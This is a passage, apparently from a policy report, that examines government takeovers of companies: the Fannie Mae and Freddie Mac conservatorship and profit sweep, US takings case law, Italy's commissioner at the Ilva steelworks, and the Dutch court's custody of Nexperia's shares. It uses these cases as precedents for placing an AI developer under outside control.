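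In 2014 the agencies criticized the early plans of 11 large banks for unrealistic assumptions, such as expecting customers and counterparties to behave helpfully in a crisis. In April 2016 they jointly rejected the plans of five of the eight largest US banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. Wells Fargo's second attempt also failed, and in December the agencies barred the bank from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies. They lifted the restrictions the following April after it submitted a better plan.

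This suggests that review with penalties can improve the plans, at least on paper. In 2024, however, the agencies still found weaknesses in four of the eight largest banks' plans for winding down their derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on things such as interest rates. The FDIC considered Citigroup's plan not credible, but the Federal Reserve disagreed, so the harsher penalties did not apply.

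It is harder to know whether the plans would work, because none of those eight banks has failed since writing one. SVB filed its first plan, under a separate FDIC rule, only about three months before it collapsed. Regulators had spent years preparing for the failure of Credit Suisse, a Swiss bank, but when it got into trouble the same month as SVB, the Swiss government arranged its sale to a competitor, UBS, instead of using the prepared resolution.

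The most useful part of a bank's living will may be its inventory. In 2025 the FDIC told large banks to drop the hypothetical failure scenario from the plans they submit to it and focus on the information it would need to run a bank briefly and sell it. A receiver who takes over on a Friday probably doesn't need a prediction of how the bank would fail, but does need to know who can operate the payment system on Monday.

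### The takeover of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, package them into securities and guarantee investors against borrowers' defaults. They support roughly 70 percent of US home loans, according to KIOS's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026). Congress created both companies, but private shareholders owned them when house prices began to fall.

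The Housing and Economic Recovery Act, which became law on July 30, 2008, created a new regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA). Under the U.S. Code's *Authority over critically undercapitalized regulated entities*, the agency's director can appoint the agency itself as conservator or receiver, so the same body can both supervise a company and run it. The law also allows milder measures at a company short of capital, such as ordering it to elect a new board or dismiss directors.

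The director placed both companies in conservatorship on September 6, less than six weeks later. Both had met their minimum capital requirements based on their June figures, and both boards consented to the conservatorship. The stated aim was to stabilize the companies and eventually return them to normal business.

The Treasury agreed to provide each company with up to $100 billion, and later raised the limits. In return it received preferred shares, which are paid before common stock, and the right to buy 79.9 percent of each company's common stock for almost nothing. The preferred shares carried an annual dividend of 10 percent of the amount the Treasury was owed. The other shareholders kept their shares, but the companies could not pay them dividends without the Treasury's permission.

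When a company's profits didn't cover the dividend it owed the Treasury, it borrowed the difference from the Treasury, which increased its next dividend. For example, a company that owed the Treasury 100 and earned only 4 would have to borrow 6 to pay a 10% dividend. It would then owe 106, and the next year's dividend would be 10.6.

### The 2012 profit sweep

In August 2012 the FHFA and the Treasury replaced the 10 percent dividend with a quarterly payment of all of each company's net worth above a small reserve. A company with nothing above the reserve would pay nothing. This arrangement became known as the Net Worth Sweep.

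The government said the sweep ended the circular borrowing and preserved the Treasury's remaining support for the mortgage market. The sweep would have helped the companies in a bad year, but they were about to have very good years. In 2013 they paid the Treasury $130 billion, compared with the $19 billion they would have owed under the old dividend, according to the July 2026 appeals court opinion in *Fairholme Funds, Inc v. Federal Housing Finance Agency*, published by FindLaw. By the end of 2022 the difference had reached $151.2 billion.

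The sweep also stopped the companies from building up the capital they would need to leave conservatorship. *The GSEs and the Net Worth Sweep*, from the American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, argues that the government had come to value its control over housing and that officials allegedly knew profits were on the way. The timing gives this some support. About two weeks before the announcement, both agencies received a report showing that the companies' latest quarterly profits exceeded the 10 percent dividend, and they then made a "renewed push" to adopt the sweep.

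The Treasury and the official running the companies were part of the same government, and the Treasury gained from every extra dollar the companies paid it. A bank receiver has a legal duty to get the best return on the assets it sells. The FHFA's duty is looser, because the 2008 law lets it act in the best interests of the companies "or the Agency".

### *Collins v. Yellen* and the jury verdict

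Shareholders sued to undo the sweep. In *Collins v. Yellen* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FHFA could sacrifice the companies' interests if it reasonably believed this served the public. Because the agency had acted within its powers, a clause in the 2008 law prevented courts from blocking its decision.

The Court also held that the president must be able to dismiss the FHFA's director without giving a reason. President Biden replaced the director that same day. Each new administration can therefore change how the two companies are run without a shareholder vote.

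In the one claim for money that survived, shareholders argued that the sweep broke the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, an unwritten promise in their shareholder contracts. Under this covenant, a party with broad discretion may not use it arbitrarily or unreasonably to defeat what the other side could reasonably expect.

The first jury could not agree on a verdict. In 2023 a second jury found for the shareholders and awarded $612.4 million, which grew to $812 million with interest. The shareholders had measured their loss by the $1.6 billion fall in share value on the day of the announcement. The award before interest was about 0.4 percent of the $151.2 billion in extra payments, partly because the shares were already cheap by 2012 and the lawsuit was about their lost value, not the dividends.

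The FHFA appealed, arguing that *Collins* had already decided the issue. In July 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the judgment. It reasoned that *Collins* concerned the agency's legal authority, while the jury had decided whether shareholders could reasonably have expected the sweep. Paying damages also does not force a conservator to reverse its actions. The court refused some shareholders' demand for $48 billion in restitution because that would have interfered with the conservatorship, according to Orrick's *D.C. Circuit affirms $812M judgment against FHFA over Net Worth Sweep* (2026).

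This protection is limited because the sweep broke the covenant by being unprecedented. The appeals court pointed out that if the FHFA sold new shares and imposed another sweep, the buyers could not claim to be surprised. A government that states in advance how a conservator may treat shareholders can therefore avoid most claims of this kind, though investors will pay less for the shares.

### Eighteen years in conservatorship

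The companies stopped paying the sweep in cash, but the government adds their profits to what they owe the Treasury. That debt is now roughly $388 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Michael Burry Points To Recent Court Ruling And 2027–28 Ownership Review*. The companies borrowed about $191 billion from the Treasury and paid it over $300 billion in dividends, none of which reduced the debt. Their original shares still trade, and investors are mostly betting on how the government will eventually treat them.

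President Trump tried to end the conservatorships in his first term and failed. In his second, he appointed Bill Pulte to lead the FHFA. Pulte fired many of the companies' directors and made himself chairman of both boards. Federal law bars the FHFA's director from holding any position at either company. Simon Johnson, an economist whom Pulte removed from one of the boards, told KIOS that the move was legally dubious. The FHFA maintains that Pulte has the authority.

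The sale stalled after Trump also made Pulte acting director of national intelligence in mid-2026, according to *Trump administration's plan to spin off mortgage giants Fannie and Freddie* (Delouya, 2026). The government kept running the companies, and in August it dismissed a dozen Fannie Mae officials (National Mortgage News, *Trump administration dismisses a dozen officials from Fannie Mae*, 2026). The effort had collapsed by November, according to *How the push to privatization fell apart at Fannie Mae* (Pascus, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said he expects to address the companies' ownership in 2027 or 2028.

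One legitimate reason for the delay is that a sale could make home loans more expensive. Investors accept low returns on mortgage securities because they believe the government backs them, and a sale might weaken that belief. Delouya quotes Susan Wachter, a professor at the Wharton School, who doubts that anyone in 2008 expected the conservatorships to last 18 years.

The 2008 law also gave nobody a strong reason to end the conservatorships. It set no deadline, and shareholders cannot propose a plan, as they can in Chapter 11 once the company's exclusive right to propose one ends. Even a receiver may not revoke either company's charter, so Congress would have to act to abolish them. The FHFA could end the conservatorships, but its director would lose control of two very large companies and be blamed if mortgage rates rose. PG&E's process is clearer because it sets conditions for ending a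 receivership.

### Why courts rarely treat a takeover as a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property for public use. Owners of seized banks have mostly lost claims for this compensation in the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that handles most large claims for money against the federal government. They have lost even though a takeover closely resembles a taking, since officials occupy the offices, run the business and may sell it.

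In *California Housing Securities* (1992), a shareholder of a seized savings and loan association argued that the government had physically taken its property. The court replied that the association had never had the right to keep regulators out, because it had chosen to operate with federal deposit insurance under rules that allowed them to take it over. Two years later, in *Golden Pacific*, the court applied the same reasoning to a New York bank whose owner denied that it had been insolvent.

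In *Branch v. United States* (1995), the court again found no taking, even though Maine National Bank was solvent when an affiliated bank failed in January 1991. Federal law made affiliated banks responsible for each other's losses to the insurance fund, so the FDIC sent Maine National a bill that it could not pay, and regulators closed it. Being solvent before such a bill is therefore not enough to win a takings case, at least for a bank that accepted insurance on those terms.

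Shareholders of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also lost their takings claim over the sweep. In August 2025 the Federal Circuit followed its own 2022 decision that the companies lacked the property interests needed for such a claim because Congress had given the conservator such broad authority, according to Orrick's *Federal appellate sides with Fannie and Freddie in shareholder suit* (2025).

This reasoning is somewhat circular. If a law that lets the government take control of a company also removes the owners' right to object, Congress could avoid compensating any company's owners by passing such a law first. The usual reply is that owners entered the business knowing the rules and received something valuable in return, such as deposit insurance. That is persuasive for banks, but less so for people who bought Fannie Mae shares before 2008. The law had allowed a conservator since 1992, but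 the power to put the agency's interests ahead of the company's was new in 2008.

A second obstacle for shareholders is proving that they lost anything. In 2008 the government took nearly 80 percent of the insurer AIG as a condition of an $85 billion loan. A trial judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares, but he awarded no damages because AIG would have gone bankrupt without the loan. An appeals court later threw out the case because the claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders. The argument that shareholders lost nothing is much weaker when the company is healthy.

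Owners outside banking have had more success challenging government takeovers in court. In 1943 the government took over the Pewee Coal Company's mine for several months to prevent a strike, leaving its managers to operate it on the government's behalf. In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though it was temporary and served an urgent public purpose. The company recovered only $2,241, the cost of a wage increase it had paid under government control. In 1952 the Court ended President Truman's seizure of the steel mills because Congress had not authorized it.

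In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court required the government to compensate farmers for raisins they had to hand over under a federal price-support program. The government argued that the farmers had chosen to enter a regulated market. The Court answered that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government can make conditional on giving up property.

The bank cases therefore rest heavily on a bargain in which the owners accepted close supervision, including the risk of seizure, in return for a charter and government insurance. AI developers today have made no such bargain, so they would have a stronger claim to compensation. But *Pewee Coal* suggests that compensation for a temporary takeover can be limited to the losses caused by the government's decisions, rather than the value of the whole company.

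## The Ilva steelworks: control removed for breach of environmental duties

In June 2013 the Italian government took over Ilva, the country's largest steelmaker, because its plant in the southern city of Taranto was endangering people's health. The commissioner put in charge was supposed to protect people living near the plant, whereas US bank conservators mostly step in to protect depositors and an insurance fund. The government didn't have to show that Ilva was insolvent, which makes the case the closest precedent for replacing an AI developer's leadership over a breach of its safety duties.

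The Ilva case is not encouraging. The owners never regained control, the safety works ran years late, and the most polluting part of the plant kept operating until the courts closed it in November 2026.

### How the plant affected health

The plant opened in 1965 and covers about 1,500 hectares next to Taranto, a city of some 200,000 people. The state owned most of Ilva until 1995, when the Riva group, a family steel business, bought it. Much of the danger came from the "hot area", where Ilva turned coal into coke and melted iron ore in blast furnaces. In 2002, judges closed the coke ovens at another Ilva plant, in Genoa, after studies linked their emissions to a high local death rate. A blast furnace there closed in 2005, and Ilva moved all of Genoa's hot production to Taranto.

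The European Court of Human Rights' *Affaire Cordella et autres c. Italie* (2019) summarizes two decades of research on Taranto. An early study for the World Health Organization, using data up to 1994, found that men in the Taranto area died of cancer 10.6 percent more often than men in the wider region. That comparison can't separate the effects of the steelworks from those of smoking, poverty or other local industries. A 2016 study of 321,356 people who had lived in or near the city between 1996 and 2010 found a causal link between dust and sulfur dioxide from Ilva and higher death rates from cancer, kidney disease and cardiovascular disease. The pollution had also reached the food supply. After a 2010 report of dioxins in local meat, the regional authorities ordered the slaughter of nearly 2,000 animals.

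### The 2012 seizure

In July 2012 a judge in Taranto ordered the hot area seized and put several people under house arrest, including Emilio Riva, the head of the family. Court-appointed experts had attributed 386 deaths over 13 years to industrial emissions. In October the environment ministry gave Ilva a stricter permit that included the judge's safety measures.

Closing the hot area would have put thousands of people out of work, so the government overrode the judge. Decree-Law 207 of December 2012 gave Ilva its plant back and let it operate for up to 36 months if it followed the new permit. It also created an independent overseer, essentially a monitor. The judge argued that the decree violated the constitutional right to health. In April 2013 the Constitutional Court rejected the challenge, on the understanding that Ilva would obey the permit and the authorities would punish any breaches.

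This arrangement soon collapsed. In May the judge ordered the seizure of €8.1 billion from the Riva group, the amount experts estimated it had saved by not making the plant safe. Ilva's board resigned, and on June 4 the government issued Decree-Law 61.

### Decree-Law 61, clause by clause

An Italian decree-law takes effect immediately but lapses unless Parliament approves it within 60 days. Parliament approved this one in August 2013 with amendments, including one that abolished the overseer. Servizio del Bilancio del Senato's *A.S. 941* (2013), an analysis by the Senate's budget office, sets out the amended version:

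- The decree covered companies with at least 1,000 employees that ran a plant of national strategic interest.
- The trigger was serious danger to health and the environment caused by repeated breaches of the company's environmental permit.
- The cabinet decided whether to intervene. The prime minister then had seven days to appoint a commissioner, and the environment minister appointed a deputy.
- The term was 12 months, which the government could extend to a maximum of 36.
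- The commissioner took over all the board's powers. The owners could not manage the company, and the shareholders' meeting lost its powers for the whole term.
- The majority owner kept a right to information and could comment on the plans.
- Three experts chosen by the environment minister had 60 days to draft an environmental plan. The public had 30 days to comment on it.
- The commissioner then wrote an industrial plan that fitted the environmental one. Ministers had to approve both.
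- The environmental plan could change the timing of the permit's requirements but not their content. The company had to complete them within 36 months of the law's entry into force, or by August 2016.
- Revenue stayed with the commissioner as far as he needed it to run the company and carry out the permit. Any surplus could go toward cleaning up the site.
- Judges had to release money seized in related criminal cases. The owners could never reclaim what the commissioner spent on the permit.

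For later cases, the amended decree required ISPRA, the national environmental agency, to establish the breach after hearing the company's side. Parliamentary committees also had to give an opinion. Neither safeguard applied to Ilva, because a separate article, citing urgency, declared that the company already met the conditions. The government therefore made the finding that gave it control of the company. There was plenty of evidence against Ilva, but skipping these safeguards would be dangerous where the facts were less clear.

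The owners kept their shares, as in most of the cases so far, but they had no vote and no say over the money. The budget office asked what would happen if the company's resources didn't cover the urgent works, and whether spending the seized funds might make the company less able to pay its debts.

### Enrico Bondi's two jobs

The first commissioner, Enrico Bondi, had been Ilva's chief executive from April 2013 until the board resigned in late May. The government suspended the owners who had hired him and put him back in charge with more power. He could not have served as a Chapter 11 trustee, because US law excludes anyone who was an officer of the company in the two years before the bankruptcy.

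There was a case for choosing Enrico Bondi. He had made his name rescuing Parmalat, an Italian food company that collapsed in 2003 after a huge fraud. He already worked at Ilva, so he could start at once, and he had been there for less than two months, so nobody could blame him for decades of pollution.

But in July 2013 he sent regional officials a report by the company's consultants that blamed smoking and alcohol for Taranto's excess cancers. The government had appointed him because the plant was making people ill, yet he passed on the kind of defense the old owners might have offered.

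The decree limited the damage a biased commissioner could do. Bondi's deputy was Edo Ronchi, a former environment minister, and three experts wrote the environmental plan. Bondi's views therefore affected how fast the company carried out the plan more than what the plan contained. He was not independent of the government either, since the prime minister could replace him by the same procedure used to appoint him. The government did so in June 2014, choosing Piero Gnudi, another former minister.

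### Insolvency and the sale to ArcelorMittal

The budget office was right to worry about money. In December 2013 the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court for most cases, annulled the €8.1 billion seizure. Ilva was losing money, and banks were reluctant to lend to it. In January 2015 the government put it into extraordinary administration, the Italian insolvency procedure for large companies, under three commissioners.

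The government switched to a different procedure after 19 months, so Decree-Law 61's 36-month limit never forced it to return the company to the Riva family. Outsiders stayed in charge, and the family now ranked behind creditors whom the company couldn't pay.

In 2017 the government chose a group led by ArcelorMittal, then the world's largest steelmaker, to take over the business for €1.8 billion. The group also promised to invest about €2.4 billion, a little under half of it in environmental works. ArcelorMittal took charge in November 2018, days before Ilva would have run out of cash, according to a Reuters report in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European Court of Human Rights condemns Italy for failing to protect citizens* (2019). ArcelorMittal first leased the plant and never completed the purchase, although the press called the deal a sale. The old Ilva company, still run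 by commissioners, remained the owner.

### Legal immunity for the managers

Anyone who took over the plant risked prosecution for pollution that would continue until the environmental work was finished. Decree-Law 61 gave the commissioner, his deputy and the experts some protection. If they followed the plans, the law treated them as having taken adequate precautions against certain offenses. The commissioner was also not liable for poor financial results unless he acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

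A 2015 decree went further by excluding criminal and administrative liability for actions that carried out the environmental plan. In 2016, the government extended this protection to the future buyer.

Some protection was reasonable, because a competent manager won't take over a dangerous plant if each day of operation could lead to a criminal charge for conditions somebody else created. An outside trustee at an AI developer might ask for similar protection against lawsuits over models the previous managers released.

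The managers' immunity depended on following a plan whose deadlines the government kept extending, so a manager who was years behind the original schedule could still be protected. Managers would have had more reason to hurry if immunity for unfinished work had ended on fixed dates.

Parliament withdrew ArcelorMittal's immunity in the autumn of 2019, and within days the company announced it was leaving. It had other reasons to leave, including weak demand for steel and large losses in Taranto. The two sides settled in 2020, and in 2021 Invitalia, a state investment agency, invested €400 million and became a partner in the business, which took the name Acciaierie d'Italia. In 2023 a new government restored a form of immunity.

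The partners then fell out over who should provide more money. In February 2024, at Invitalia's request, the government placed Acciaierie d'Italia in extraordinary administration, and state-appointed commissioners again ran the plant. The immediate reason this time was a shortage of money.

### The European judgments

In *Cordella*, 180 current and former residents of the area complained that Italy had failed to protect them. In January 2019 the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found violations of the rights to private and family life and to an effective remedy, according to its press release, *The Italian authorities failed to protect the applicants living in the areas* (2019). The court required Italy to take general measures against the continuing pollution, but it did not close the plant.

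*ILVA scandal* (2019), a statement by FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, says the victims had been unable to get redress because the government let Ilva keep operating despite several court decisions against it.

Residents also sued in Milan, where a judge asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether Italy's special rules for Ilva complied with the EU directive on industrial emissions. The court's *The operation of the Ilva steelworks must be suspended* (2024) summarizes its answer in case C-626/22. When authorities grant or review a permit, they must consider effects on health and every harmful pollutant the plant emits. If the threat to health or the environment is serious, they must suspend the plant's operation rather than keep extending the deadlines for protective measures.

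The Luxembourg court left the Milan judges to decide whether the threat was serious enough. In July 2026 the Milan Court of Appeal ordered the hot area shut down within three months unless the operators removed all the asbestos and reduced dust to safe levels, according to UA.News' *Italy's Court of Cassation rejects appeals over shutdown of Taranto furnaces*. A child with a rare genetic mutation and members of a parents' association had brought the case.

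The companies run by the government's commissioners challenged the order, but the Milan court twice refused to suspend it (Williams, *The blockade of the blast furnaces for the former Ilva of Taranto*, 2026). Meanwhile, the government passed a measure that let the plant stay preheated until December 15 so that it could restart if the appeal succeeded (SteelOrbis, *Former Ilva*). On October 29 the Court of Cassation rejected the appeals, and the furnaces shut down in early November. More than 2,000 tonnes of asbestos were still in the plant, according to Online News' *Ex Ilva, la Cassazione conferma lo stop agli altiforni* (2026).

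### The latest sale

Two attempts to sell the business had already failed in 2025. Ten days after the court's decision, the commissioners received binding offers from Arvedi, an Italian steelmaker that had belonged to the losing consortium in 2017, and Jindal Steel International, an Indian group. CosmoPolis' *Ex Ilva, settimane decisive per la vendita* compares the original bids:

| | Arvedi | Jindal |
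|---|---|---|
| Investment | About €3 billion | €1.5 billion |
| Electric furnaces in Taranto | Two, making 3 million tonnes a year each | One, making 2 million tonnes a year |
| Steel slabs imported from Oman | None mentioned | 4 million tonnes |
| Eventual workforce | 4,500 to 5,000 | 3,500 to 4,000 |

Jindal later raised its planned investment to €7.5 billion and added a possible second furnace. But some of this money would go to Jindal's operations abroad, according to SteelOrbis' *Jindal ups the stakes with €7.5 billion investment plan*. The commissioners were still assessing the bids at the end of November.

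Both bidders would make steel in Taranto with electric furnaces, which need no coke ovens. Either plan would probably make the air much cleaner, but it would also cut thousands of jobs at a company with about 8,000 direct employees. Arvedi has made its offer conditional on local acceptance of its industrial, environmental and employment plans. That would give residents some influence over the plant's redesign, whereas Decree-Law 61 had only let them comment on a draft.

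### How far the works fell behind

The main deadline moved by almost eight years:

| Decision | Time allowed for the works |
|---|---|
| Permit and decree of late 2012 | Up to 36 months, or until late 2015 |
| Decree-Law 61 of 2013 | Until August 2016 |
| Further decrees, 2015 and 2016 | Into 2017 |
| Decree of September 2017 | Until August 2023 |

The government did not approve the environmental plan until March 2014, nine months after it took over the company. In 2015 it decided to treat the plan as carried out if Ilva completed 80 percent of the measures due by July 31 of that year.

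This target didn't depend on how much pollution each measure prevented. Suppose a plan has ten measures, eight costing €10 million each and two costing €500 million each. A company that finishes the eight cheap ones has completed 80 percent of the measures but only about 7 percent of the work by cost. PG&E's count of miles cleared of trees had a similar weakness.

One of the big jobs at Ilva was roofing the yards that stored ore and coal, because the wind blew dust from them into the neighbouring Tamburi district. The 2012 permit allowed 36 months for this. Construction began in 2018, and ArcelorMittal finished it in about 2020.

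In 2017 the regional environmental agency found that pollution had fallen because much of the coke plant, the main source of cancer-causing substances, was temporarily closed. The works Ilva had finished were not the main reason, and the agency warned that the improvement could disappear once everything was running again. An earlier report had found excessive dioxin levels in Tamburi in 2016. In October 2026, prosecutors asked for the house arrest of two former managers and an ISPRA official over potentially carcinogenic emissions in 2022 and 2023. None of the three has yet been convicted in that case, but the emissions at issue came well after the original deadlines.

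### Why the works were late

One explanation is that the environmental work cost more than anyone running the plant could pay. The seizure order had put the savings from past neglect at €8.1 billion, more than four times the price ArcelorMittal agreed to pay for the business. When the commissioner lost access to that money, he had to fund the work from the revenue of a loss-making plant. The Riva family agreed in 2017 to give up about €1.3 billion, but by then the government had extended the deadlines several times.

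The works required by the permit went slowly because they were expensive. But a company that can't afford to meet its permit would normally have to stop, so cost doesn't explain why the furnaces kept running without them.

The other explanation is that the state wanted the plant open, and the evidence for this is strong. The government overrode the seizure in 2012, kept extending the deadlines, and backed the commissioners' attempts to keep the hot area running in 2026. The preamble to Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Decreto-legge 10 dicembre 2013, n. 136* (2013) calls continued production at strategic plants a national priority. Less than a year before a general election, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni promised that the government would do "whatever it can" to protect output and said it had committed around €5 billion, according to Reuters' *Italy's top court upholds shutdown of former Ilva steelworks*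 (2026).

Ministers had a serious argument for keeping the plant open. The 2013 preamble lists the environment and health among the reasons for continuity, alongside jobs. A closed steelworks still leaves polluted soil and asbestos, but earns no money to remove them. The shutdown also hurt people outside the company. A decree going through the Senate in late November extended wage support to 4,200 contractors' workers, according to Sky TG24's *Jindal rilancia l'offerta per l'ex Ilva, investimenti da 7,5 miliardi* (2026).

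The argument is much weaker after the first few years, because the plant kept running and the money for the works still didn't arrive. In 2013 the Constitutional Court accepted continued production on the condition that Ilva followed its permit. In 2018 it struck down a separate decree that had let Ilva keep using a blast furnace after an accident there killed a worker. The court found that the government had put production ahead of workers' health and lives.

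Both explanations are partly right. Lack of money delayed the environmental work, and the government's interest in jobs and steel kept the plant operating. The government also appointed the commissioners, approved their plans and set their deadlines, so the officials who could enforce the deadlines had little to gain from doing so. A government that relied on an AI developer for defense work or tax revenue could end up in the same position after taking control of it.

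## Nexperia: a Dutch court places a chipmaker's shares with a custodian

In October 2025, a Dutch court used an existing company-law procedure to take control of the chipmaker Nexperia away from its Chinese owner, whereas Italy's government had to write a new decree before it could take over Ilva. The Dutch court needed only about a week and did not have to find that Nexperia was insolvent. More than a year later, the court's appointees still oversee the company from its Dutch headquarters, but its Chinese factories no longer follow their instructions.

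Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, makes cheap, basic chips that operate car parts such as headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes. Wingtech, a Chinese technology company, bought it in 2019 and owns it through a Hong Kong company, Yuching Holding. Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive. *Nexperia* (Hennis, 2025), a lawyer's account of the case, reports that Zhang holds 15 percent of Wingtech and the Chinese government indirectly holds 30 percent.

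### The inquiry procedure

The Enterprise Chamber is a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears company disputes. Three judges sit with two lay members who have a financial background, according to AMS Advocaten's *The first phase and well-founded reasons*. They can order an inquiry into how a company is run. Dutch law lets several kinds of applicant ask for one, as AMS Advocaten's *Access to the inquiry procedure* and Law & More's *Inquiry proceedings (Enterprise Chamber)* explain:

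- shareholders with a large enough stake, which is 1 percent in companies with more than €22.5 million of issued capital;
- the company itself, or its trustee in bankruptcy;
- a trade union with members in the business;
- the Advocate General, a public prosecutor at the appeal court, for reasons of public interest;
- anyone who has received the right from the company's articles or by agreement with the company.

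Shareholders must first send their objections to the board in writing and give it time to respond. A company that applies on its own behalf can skip this step.

The last two routes would be useful to a safety regulator. A public official could apply without owning shares, and a government settling a dispute with a company could demand the right to apply as a term of the settlement. Under Delaware's custodian law, by contrast, only shareholders can apply.

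The court must order an inquiry if there are well-founded reasons to doubt the company's policy or the way it conducts its affairs. This is a lower threshold than the contempt finding in the Rikers Island case, because nobody has to prove a breach of the law or show that milder measures have failed.

The court can also impose temporary measures if the company's interests or the inquiry require them. MAAK's *The Enterprise Chamber of Amsterdam* lists the main ones, which include suspending directors, appointing new ones with a deciding vote, suspending voting rights and temporarily transferring shares. The court can order these measures before any investigator has started work. If it later finds mismanagement based on the investigators' report, it can dismiss directors, annul company decisions or dissolve the company.

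### The minister acts first

Nexperia had been talking to the Dutch economics ministry about economic security since late 2023. In late September 2025, the United States put strict export restrictions on the company. On September 30, the economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued a secret order under the Goods Availability Act, a law the government had not used since 1952.

Karremans explained the order two weeks later in a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He accused Zhang of improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company Zhang owned. Zhang had also planned to ship machines from Nexperia's German and British sites, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025).

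For up to a year, the order let the minister block decisions that could harm Nexperia's production capacity, knowledge or continuity, while ordinary production carried on. It did not replace anyone at the company. In a second letter, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs rejected many news reports' description of the order as a state seizure and compared the state's role to a supervisor's. The order was closer to the stop orders in AI safety proposals than to the appointment of an outside trustee.

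### What the court did

On October 1, the day after the minister's order, some of Zhang's fellow directors, acting on the company's behalf, asked the Enterprise Chamber for an inquiry. Taylor Wessing (2025) identifies the applicant as Nexperia's chief legal officer. The court suspended Zhang within hours, without hearing him or Wingtech. According to Hennis, the court had never before granted immediate relief without a hearing.

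An emergency hearing followed, and on October 7 the court imposed three measures:

1. It suspended Zhang as a director, so he could no longer act as chief executive.
2. It created a temporary post for an outside, non-executive director with a deciding vote. Guido Dierick filled it.
3. It transferred 99 of the 100 shares in Nexperia's holding company to a custodian, whom the court calls an administrator. The custodian is a Dutch lawyer.

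The first two measures gave the court's appointee the final say on the board. The third stopped Wingtech from using its votes to dismiss him.

| | Minister's order | Court's measures |
|---|---|---|
| Began | September 30, 2025 | October 1, 2025 |
| Who started it | The minister | Directors of Nexperia |
| Purpose | Protect Europe's supply of chips | Protect the company |
| Effect | The minister could block decisions | New people controlled the board and the shareholders' votes |
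| Position in November 2026 | Suspended for a year | Still in force |

The government says it was not responsible for the suspension or the transfer of shares. That is true in law, but the minister's order and the court's intervention affected each other. Both responded to the same conduct by Zhang. The state joined the court case to explain its order, and Nexperia's works council, which represents employees, also joined. The court counted the order and the American restrictions among the immediate dangers to the business.

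### The court's reasons and Wingtech's objections

According to Hennis, the court provisionally found in October that Zhang had told Nexperia to order €200 million of products from a Chinese company in which he had a controlling interest, and that Nexperia did not need the products and could not use them. The court thought Zhang was trying to cover the other company's losses.

Nexperia had also promised the Dutch state to set up a supervisory board with real decision-making powers, but had not done so. Shortly before the petition, Zhang had dismissed a fellow director and several key managers, which strengthened his control of the company.

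The broken promise is the more relevant ground for AI governance. OpenAI has made many promises to two attorneys general, and a court using the Dutch test could treat breaking them as a sign of bad governance, even if the agreement set no penalty.

Still, the court was protecting Nexperia from its own chief executive. An AI developer that endangers other people while making its owners richer would fit the test less easily. But Hennis thinks the Enterprise Chamber is especially willing to intervene when society's interests are involved, and the Advocate General could argue that they are.

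Wingtech disputes the findings. It says Zhang acted lawfully and in the company's best interests, and that his decisions were the main reason for Nexperia's past success, Global Times reported. At a hearing in January 2026, his lawyers said he was a successful businessman guiding Nexperia through geopolitical trouble and that the government's move had blindsided Wingtech, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*.

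Hennis points out that acting without hearing the owner may violate the right to a fair hearing, and that transferring shares interferes with the right to property under the European Convention on Human Rights. The court justified this by saying that Nexperia's survival was at risk, so it had to freeze the situation until both sides could argue their case a few days later.

That is a good justification for the first week, but a less convincing one for custody that has lasted more than a year without a final finding of mismanagement. Owners of US banks can also lose control before a hearing, but they accepted that risk in return for deposit insurance, whereas Wingtech received nothing similar.

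### What Wingtech kept and lost

Yuching Holding still owns Nexperia. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* says the transfer is temporary and not an expropriation. The court left Yuching one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive information. Yuching lost its majority of the votes, and with it the power to choose who runs the company.

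A custodian's powers depend on the terms of the appointment. AMS Advocaten's *Transfer of shares under administration* discusses a dispute over whether a custodian could transfer shares to a third party. The Enterprise Chamber had set no specific restrictions, so the custodian had a general mandate to manage the shares. An owner would want the court to include any limits, such as a ban on selling, in the original order.

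Wingtech still legally owns Nexperia, but this has not protected its investors. Its shares lost more than 70 percent of their value between the start of 2026 and November 16, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). The court case may not explain all of that fall, but the shares dropped 8.6 percent in one day after Wingtech announced a new ruling against it.

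### China's export controls

On October 4, 2025, while the Dutch proceedings were still secret, China began requiring licenses for exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. The restriction came after both the minister's order and Zhang's first suspension, so it is hard to tell which provoked it.

It was effective because of how Nexperia makes chips. Its factories in Germany and Britain produce silicon wafers, and plants in Asia cut the wafers into chips, then package and test them. About 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments had come from one plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Customers soon ran short of chips. Honda had to stop making some cars, and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers.

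The court had ordered everyone involved to keep the case secret so that they could look for a solution. Wingtech revealed it anyway, and the court lifted the order on October 13. At the end of the month, Wingtech insisted that any deal to restart exports must include Zhang's return, according to Bloomberg's *Nexperia’s Chinese Owner Demands Reinstatement of Ousted CEO* (2025).

China eased the restrictions without getting that. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping, the two governments announced on November 1 that exports would resume. Karremans suspended his order on November 19. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presented the suspension as a response to China's goodwill. Nexperia still had to tell him about any transfer of production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

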